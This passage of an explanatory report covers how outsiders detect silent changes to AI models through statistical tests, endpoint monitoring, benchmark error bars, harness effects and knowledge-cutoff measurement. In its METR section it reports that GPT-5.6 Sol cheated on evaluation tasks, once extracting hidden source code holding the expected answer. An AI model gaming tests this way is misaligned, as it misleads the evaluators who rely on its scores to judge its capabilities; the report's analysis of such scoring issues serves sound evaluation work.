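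Here p and p′ are independent answers from the old model, q and q′ are independent answers from the new one, and E is the average over all such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If the models are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If they differ, answers from the same model tend to match each other better than they match the other model's answers, and the MMD rises.

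Suppose Larch 4 answers a one-word question with "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20% of the time, and an update makes the two words equally likely. Two answers from the old model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the new model match with probability 0.5, as do one answer from each model. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

An outsider has only samples, and two samples from one unchanged model will rarely give a distance of exactly zero, so the test compares the observed distance with the distances from the random splits. If nothing changed, "before" and "after" are arbitrary labels, and a random split should quite often give a distance as large as the observed one. The share of splits that do is the p-value. If 8 of 1,000 splits reach the observed distance, p is 0.008, which is below the usual limits of 0.05 and 0.01, so the outsider would conclude that the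 model's answers had changed.

Gao and colleagues measured how often the test succeeds by altering open models. They quantised some and watermarked others by biasing their word choices so that software could later recognise the text. They prompted the models with 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected an average of ten answers per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights much less often.

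It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. This held even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia, so an outsider doesn't have to guess what a developer trained on.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can query a model) that offered Meta's Llama models, and compared their answers with those from the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave significantly different answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed this connection and shared no results with the providers before publication.

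Cai, Shi and colleagues had less success with the method in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). When they tried it on a smaller model that they had quantised, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach by chance. They also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, apparently because of differences in serving software.

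*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports better detection than existing methods, but its test requires an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. It therefore cannot be used on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the models in most of the disputes about reassessment.

### Continuous monitoring

An outsider who doesn't know when an update will come has to test constantly, so the cost of each test matters. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. These log-probabilities are far more informative than the text. If an update lowered the probability of "yes" from 71% to 69%, an outsider would need thousands of answers to detect the change from the text alone.

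Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the letter "x", requested one token and recorded the log-probabilities. These fluctuate even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log-probability over repeated requests, took the mean absolute difference between two sets of averages, and ran a permutation test like the one above.

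One study compared detection methods on 290 altered versions of five open models, using a score on which a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Tracking log-probabilities scored 0.915, and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, but doing so every hour would cost $332 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, over two thousand times as much as tracking log-probabilities.

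The team then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models with published weights, which companies other than the developer often host. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. None of the suspected changes was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Together with the unstable fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis found, this suggests that OpenAI's backend can change often with little effect on the answers, though the team deliberately set its alarm to ignore small shifts.

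Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, as low as it will go. With two candidates, the probability of the leading one is

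1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead in the model's internal scores and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a tie gives each token 50%. If an update moves one of them ahead by just 0.05, its probability jumps to 99.3%. A handful of answers is then enough to reveal a tiny change in the weights.

Over 23 days, the team found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one on 29 January 2026. The method failed on two endpoints because the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced.

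Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour on a model that never changes, would raise about 438 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Stability Monitor, that avoids this by accumulating evidence over successive rounds and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. In December 2025 it flagged a change in a model hosted by a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

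Several tests from 2026 check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the biases models show when asked for random answers, such as picking certain numbers or coin-flip results too often. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some it reliably gets wrong. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for differences in how honest providers serve the same model, and it met its false-alarm target on all 26 plain honest endpoints.

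| Method | What the tester needs | Smallest change reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Text | 42 steps of fine-tuning, caught more than half the time | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities | One step of fine-tuning | $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues) | First token at minimum temperature | One step of fine-tuning | $2.20 a year for hourly tests |
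| Stability Monitor (Leshin and colleagues) | Text | Temperature cut from 0.7 to 0.6, caught after 18 rounds | 800 short requests per round |
| Knowledge questions (Fang and colleagues) | Text | Another model answering 15% of requests | About $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, plus scoring on the tester's own hardware | Another model answering 10% of requests | Cents per audit |

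Cost is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to testing, but contracts may be. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read as prohibiting it.

### The prime-number test of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the best-known claim that a model had changed. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, one of which was to say whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. The headline of Confino (2023), *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple*, presented this as the loss of a simple mathematical skill.

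Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton University, disagreed, pointing out in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Without doing any mathematics, a program that always printed "prime" would score 100% on this test, and one that always printed "composite" would score zero. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that the study contained no evidence of lost ability.

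GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern and seemed to improve enormously between March and June. A watchdog relying on this test could have argued that the improvement was large enough to require a new safety assessment, even though the model had only switched its default guess.

Chen and colleagues' later figures are harder to dismiss. On a test that included composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If half of the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the March version must have been using a better method. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to GPT-4 reasoning step by step less often when asked to. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, since a model may keep an ability but stop using it in response to a particular prompt.

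Part of their argument was that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which developers never repeat for a given model, so a later update would mostly alter behaviour. This was a reasonable presumption in 2023, but it is a poor one now that developers get much of their progress from post-training.

The programmer Simon Willison also doubted that GPT-4 had declined. *20th July 2023* (Willison, 2023) records his view that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, and that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue. OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions as different snapshots but hadn't told people how they differed.

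### The Claude bugs of 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, confirmed the decline and attributed it to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs caused Anthropic's systems to send some requests to the wrong servers, insert odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and choose lower-quality responses too often. At the worst point, the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

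*17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, although its account is detailed and embarrassing enough to be credible. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Serving Claude on three hardware platforms made this harder, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes. On 12 September, five days before it closed the incident, Anthropic was still adding Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models in *Model output quality* (2025).

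The users had correctly detected a change, but it didn't call for a new assessment of dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic's account is right, nobody had retrained the model or made it more capable. Someone who tested Claude before and after the repairs, in late August and late September, might also have measured a real improvement and mistaken it for an unannounced update. OpenAI's repair of its image encoder a year later could have misled testers in the same way.

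A bug that affects only some requests is also hard to catch with the MMD test. If a share s of the answers comes from a faulty version, the distance is only s² times what it would be if all of them did. At 16%, that is about a fortieth. The tests for dishonest resellers should do better, because they are designed to find a minority of substituted answers.

### A significant difference and a gain in capability

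A low p-value shows that two sets of answers probably came from different distributions. It doesn't show which model is better, because the distance MMD(P, Q) equals MMD(Q, P). An update that ruins a model can produce the same distance as one that greatly improves it.

The distance is only a rough guide to how much a model's ability has changed. Gao and colleagues compared it with differences in accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and found that it accounted for about 39% of the variation in those differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models were far apart even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish. In the audit of Llama endpoints, one provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although it was supposedly the same model.

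Greater sensitivity doesn't help with this, because a method that detects one step of fine-tuning will flag changes that no safety framework would count as material. It can also miss changes that matter. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can alter the length of a model's answers without affecting the first token. A developer might likewise raise a model's performance considerably, by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools, while a monitor that reads one token per request detects no change. Monitoring that finds no changes therefore can't rule out an update that met a trigger for a new assessment.

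Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that set different obligations for these cases. If a model's answers drift beyond a set limit under an unchanged name, the developer would have to update its documentation. If the developer alters a component such as the system prompt, the tools or the computation allowed per answer, it would have to log and disclose the change. It would have to run a full new evaluation only after a large enough shift in capability benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses, or the appearance of a new dangerous capability. Their numerical limits are only illustrations, and they warn that developers could tune their models to whichever tests the rules use. Under this scheme, a positive result from any of the monitoring methods would justify asking the developer what it had changed, but an outsider would still need evidence of the model's current capabilities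 to argue that a reassessment was due.

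## Benchmark gains as evidence of a large enough change

Benchmarks are the most accessible evidence of what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers usually announce a new version with a table of scores. A higher score doesn't by itself show that an update met a trigger, because the gain may be due to chance, too small to matter, or the result of a change in how the developer ran the test. Most triggers also exist because of particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which few public benchmarks measure.

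### Sampling error

Suppose Larch 4 solves 380 of 500 coding tasks (76%) and Larch 4.1 solves 400 (80%). The 500 tasks are only a sample of the tasks someone could have written, and a different 500 would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the typical size of this chance variation, the standard error, when a model either passes or fails each task:

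SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points for Larch 4 and 1.8 for Larch 4.1. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the gain is about 2.6 points. The 4-point gain is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +9, so the scores are compatible with no improvement.

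This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. If both models attempted the same 500, a tester can compare them task by task. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so an unusually easy set raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Suppose Larch 4.1 solves 45 tasks that Larch 4 failed, and fails 25 that Larch 4 solved. The gain is still 20 tasks, but its standard error is now

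√((45 + 25)/500² − (45 − 25)²/500³) ≈ 1.7 points

and the gain is 2.4 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test. Pairing helps less when the models disagree more. With 90 tasks gained and 70 lost, the standard error would be 2.5 points, hardly better than before.

To pair two models' results question by question, outsiders need the result of every task, which a table of averages doesn't contain. They can also reduce the error by asking each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 50% on 164 questions, with a standard error of 4 points. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together cut the standard error to 1 or 2 points, so a tester could detect a difference of 2 to 4 points instead of 8.

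True standard errors are often larger than the simple formula implies. Some benchmarks include many questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

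Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results further raises the chance of mistaking noise for a real gain. A critic who checks 20 independent benchmarks on an unchanged model has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gain, using two-sided tests at the 5% level.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Going from 76% to 80% takes more improvement on some benchmarks than on others. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates a model's expected score on a benchmark to its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope α:

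expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Under the formula, a rise from 76% to 80% corresponds to 2.9 index points on WeirdML and 1.1 on ARC-AGI. An outsider who compares percentage gains without knowing the slopes can easily misjudge which update was larger.

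The index has sampling error too. Epoch AI scores o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, at 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and its successor o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). If the errors are independent, the 4.4-point gain has a standard error of about 1.3. The gain is very probably real, and equals about four months of progress at the frontier, where Epoch has measured a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

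Old scores can also change, because Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both scores from the same version of the index.

### Converting a gain into effective compute

None of the three companies currently defines a trigger as a number of index points. Their old thresholds of two, four and six times the effective compute (the training compute that earlier methods would have needed for the same performance) are still the clearest published indication of how large a change they once thought worth testing. To compare an update with these thresholds, an outsider can imitate the developers' calculation by plotting the index against the logarithm of training compute, using public figures for a family of models trained with the same methods and data. The slope of the fitted line is the number of index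 points gained per tenfold increase in compute. If the update gains g points and the slope is s, the update multiplies effective compute by 10^(g/s).

Suppose the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 3, and Larch's update gains 5 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The best estimate of the increase is 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times. Both inputs have a relative error of 30%, which combine to give about 42% in the exponent, since √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. The exponent is therefore 0.5 with a standard error of 0.21, and its 95% range is roughly 0.08 to 0.92, which corresponds to an increase of 1.2 to 8.2 times. That range includes all three old thresholds, so this gain can't show whether the update would have met a fourfold trigger.

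Larger gains don't quickly resolve the problem, because the error from the slope grows with the gain. With the same standard errors, the whole range would lie above four times only if an update gained at least about 16 points, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier. It would lie below four times only if the gain were under about 3 points. Most updates that anyone would argue about fall between these two values.

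The invented slope and its error are fairly realistic. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They had enough data to estimate the slope for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The slopes varied considerably, at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 units of capability per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The third worried them because they couldn't explain it and had no strong reason to exclude it.

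The table applies their slopes to two of the upgrades in their data. Anthropic sold both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name.

| Slope taken from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 | o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.2x | 3.2x |
| First Llama | 2.4x | 3.6x |
| Average of the three | 2.6x | 3.9x |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8x | 6.8x |

The Claude update is equivalent to less than four times the compute whichever slope is used, though only just with the last one. These figures ignore the error in the capability scores. The step from o1 to o3 is above or below four times depending on the slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives from Epoch's work a slope equivalent to about 15 index points per tenfold increase in compute, which would give an even lower estimate for the 4.4-point gain from o1 to o3, only about twice the compute.

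The rate of progress gives a rough check on these slopes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of 10 to 30 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes its estimate of about 10 times a year as conservative. If the index rises 14 points over the same year, the slope is between 9 and 14 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

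The time since a company's last full assessment is therefore also useful evidence. At those rates, a frontier developer's effective compute quadruples in five to seven months. If a company's new flagship arrives eight months after the last one it fully assessed, an outsider has some reason to expect a fourfold increase before seeing any scores. The rates are industry averages and would be a poor guide to a minor update or a small, cheap model.

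A more basic objection is that there may be no single slope. Ho and colleagues assume that a better training method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and say they lacked the data to test this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports work in which researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes whose benefit does not contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If that is right, a slope measured on Llama models could be badly wrong for a much larger model from OpenAI or Google.

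The method is also awkward for updates that come from post-training, since it expresses their effect in a kind of compute the developer didn't use. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defends the practice. It applies the same conversion to single improvements, such as a better prompt or a tool, and calls the result the "compute-equivalent gain". This allows different kinds of improvement to be compared, but the result depends on the benchmark, since a calculator might be equivalent to a huge increase in compute on arithmetic and to no increase on translation.

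### Different scores from the same model

A test score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that presents the tasks and passes the model's actions back. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, the best score was 99.9%.

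Higher spending doesn't explain the higher score, since that run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best Standard run. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the Standard harness, its score varied widely with effort, from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max". More effort didn't always raise the score, though, as "none" scored 35.2%.

People then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The news site TNW published this comparison before correcting it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, so Astra was much better at these games despite the mistake, but the same mistake could easily have changed the conclusion about a smaller update. OpenAI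 had already shown in July 2026 how much the harness matters for Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports that the same model's score tripled after OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations.

Which benchmark score matters depends on what triggers a new assessment. To find out whether a new model is better than an old one, a tester should run both with the same harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools. But if the product comes with a better harness, the higher score achieved with it is closer to what customers can do, and under the EU's code the harness alone might require a new assessment.

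Benchmark scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of the main hacking benchmarks. Most give the success rate of a single attempt, but OpenAI's own set of hacking challenges counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic's set of flawed financial contracts allows 8. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 98.6% chance of solving it at least once in 12. An outsider who compared one developer's single-attempt score with another's best of 12 could mistake the effect of extra attempts for a large difference in ability.

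Benchmark scores can rise without a general improvement in the model if the benchmark's tasks or answers get into the training data, which is called contamination. Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues looked for such inflation by estimating each model's capability separately from benchmarks that developers report and from those they don't. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It still matters here because, at their average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of effective compute. The error cancels if the old and new models' scores are equally inflated, but if only the new model's scores are inflated, an outsider will mistake the inflation for a gain in capability.

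Saturated benchmarks cause the opposite error, because once models score close to the maximum, even a large improvement barely raises the score. Willison reports OpenAI's figures for two tests of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, so that benchmark can't register any further gain. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, but Epoch estimates that only about 65% of the tasks are achievable. On that estimate, Astra solved about 65% of the achievable tasks and Sol about 47%.

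Sometimes it is unclear how a benchmark should be scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
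|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. When Epoch launched its index, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 index points, so the choice of scoring rule makes a difference of about 23 points, or over a year and a half of progress. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, relying partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

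An outsider arguing that Sol met a trigger could cite 270 hours, and OpenAI could respond with 11.3 hours. Each figure would be accurate under its own scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure seems better for comparing models, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task. But breaking into the test environment to cheat also takes skill, and it would be strange to ignore that skill when judging whether a model met a trigger on computer intrusion.

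### Do general gains predict dangerous ones?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ho and colleagues found that their general capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which are based on software tasks relevant to automated AI research. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) found that a similar score explained 97.7% of the variation across 14 reasoning models.

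These figures somewhat overstate how well the general index tracks specific abilities. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks over a long period. Someone judging an update needs to know whether a gain of 5 points over four months brings a gain in, say, hacking, and a correlation over several years is weak evidence for that. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 12, but a child who grows two centimetres in a summer hasn't necessarily learned more words.

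The general index also includes few tests of dangerous capabilities. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. Epoch rescales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber index can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability over the long run. It can still show a sudden jump by one model, which is what matters for an update.

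Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made such a jump. Epoch AI estimated that it was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and later found another very large leap with GPT-5.6 Sol. General scores would have given some warning about Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model used an internal version of Epoch's index. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of unofficial notes on the card, the company's rate of progress had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend.

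That range is wide, and its upper end may be too high. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. Breaks in a trend are also easy to find by accident. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Still, in this case the general and cyber evidence pointed the same way.

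The changes within Mythos Preview are harder to detect with a general index. Some outside testers found that an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development, was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar difference and says the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview. Epoch has a cyber score for the early one but no general score, so nobody could have used its general index to detect the change.

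Even a cyber index combines abilities that may change separately. Epoch's index mostly measures exploitation, meaning the use of a known flaw to attack a system. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. After its release, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations rose, and in May it was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to people looking for vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried the model, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

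Token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and produce during a task, also make benchmark gains harder to interpret. AISI capped each task in one of its cyber suites at 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks despite the cap, and that AISI could not have calculated a reliable time horizon without it. A developer could raise a model's score on tests like these by letting it work for longer.

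There is much less evidence for biology. The notes on the Mythos card describe a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with a model's help. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. General and biological ability improved together, but this is a single comparison between two models, run by the developer. Outsiders can't easily repeat such trials because they need expert judges and involve hazardous material.

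A model can do very well on tests of AI research without having the dangerous capability they are meant to detect. According to the same notes, Mythos Preview saturated all of Anthropic's automated tests of research tasks, yet only 1 of the 18 staff members in an internal survey thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. The survey is small and subjective, but it suggests that a watchdog shouldn't treat a perfect score on research benchmarks as proof that a model has crossed a threshold for automated research.

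METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how better access can help when benchmark scores are inconclusive. METR put the coding model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That interval spans more than two doublings, so a watchdog with only the benchmark scores could not have told whether the model was a considerable jump. METR nevertheless called it a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automated research and escape from human control. It had received confidential information from OpenAI, and it based its judgement partly on the absence of risky changes to the model's architecture and training incentives.

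A weak general score doesn't rule out a dangerous gain. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. For a model like GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, results on hacking tests are much better evidence than any general index.

Outsiders also have to choose the right model to compare with. Claude Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026, after Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. At least one hacking benchmark supports this. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. A critic could measure a large, statistically solid gain over the previous Opus model and still have no case under Anthropic's clause on off-cycle reports, because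 the company had already published a risk analysis of a stronger model.

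## Knowledge cutoffs and tokenizers as evidence of a new base model

Benchmark scores can show that a model improved, but not how. To find out whether an update has a new base model, outsiders often look at the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. They reason that a later cutoff means newer training data, that newer data means new pretraining, and that new pretraining means a large increase in computation. If all of that held, one date in the documentation could show that an old safety assessment no longer applied. It could also help show whether a release counts as a new frontier model or only a later version under Google's framework.

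### How outsiders measure a cutoff

The simplest way to find a model's knowledge cutoff is to read the developer's documentation, but the dates in it don't all mean the same thing. Anthropic says the knowledge of Claude Opus 4.7 is "most extensive and reliable" up to January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which includes the date of the newest data of any kind. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives December 2025 for the end of web crawling and February 2026 for the newest data. An outsider who compared the date of reliable knowledge for an old model with the date of the newest data for its successor could conclude that the cutoff had moved when it hadn't.

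Asking the model for its cutoff is much less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI gives. September 2021 was GPT-3.5's cutoff, so the model may have picked up the date from text about older models.

A better method is to ask about dated events and see when the answers stop being right. Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, and kept the 1,713 whose answers they considered sufficiently unpredictable. The same language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then looked for dates at which a model's average score changed. It divides the timeline into segments so as to minimise

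error within the segments + β × (number of breaks)

where β is a penalty that keeps it from treating every run of bad answers as a break.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
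| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |

At least eleven of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, from nine developers, have their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training within a week of each other, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the public web data that most of them use. Grok 4 has no break there, which is evidence against the explanation that the questions simply became harder. The shared dates are a reason to doubt Pęzik and colleagues' suggestion that Claude Sonnet 4's first break may mark the end of its initial pretraining, after which Anthropic added a limited amount of newer data. GPT-OSS-120B's only break falls on the same day as breaks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models, so it may not mark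 the end of OpenAI's data either.

Researchers who can see a model's internal probabilities don't need to ask it anything. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. The team collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated a model's average perplexity for each month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The method requires the probability of every token in a text the tester supplies, so it works on open models but not on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

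### Why stated and measured cutoffs differ

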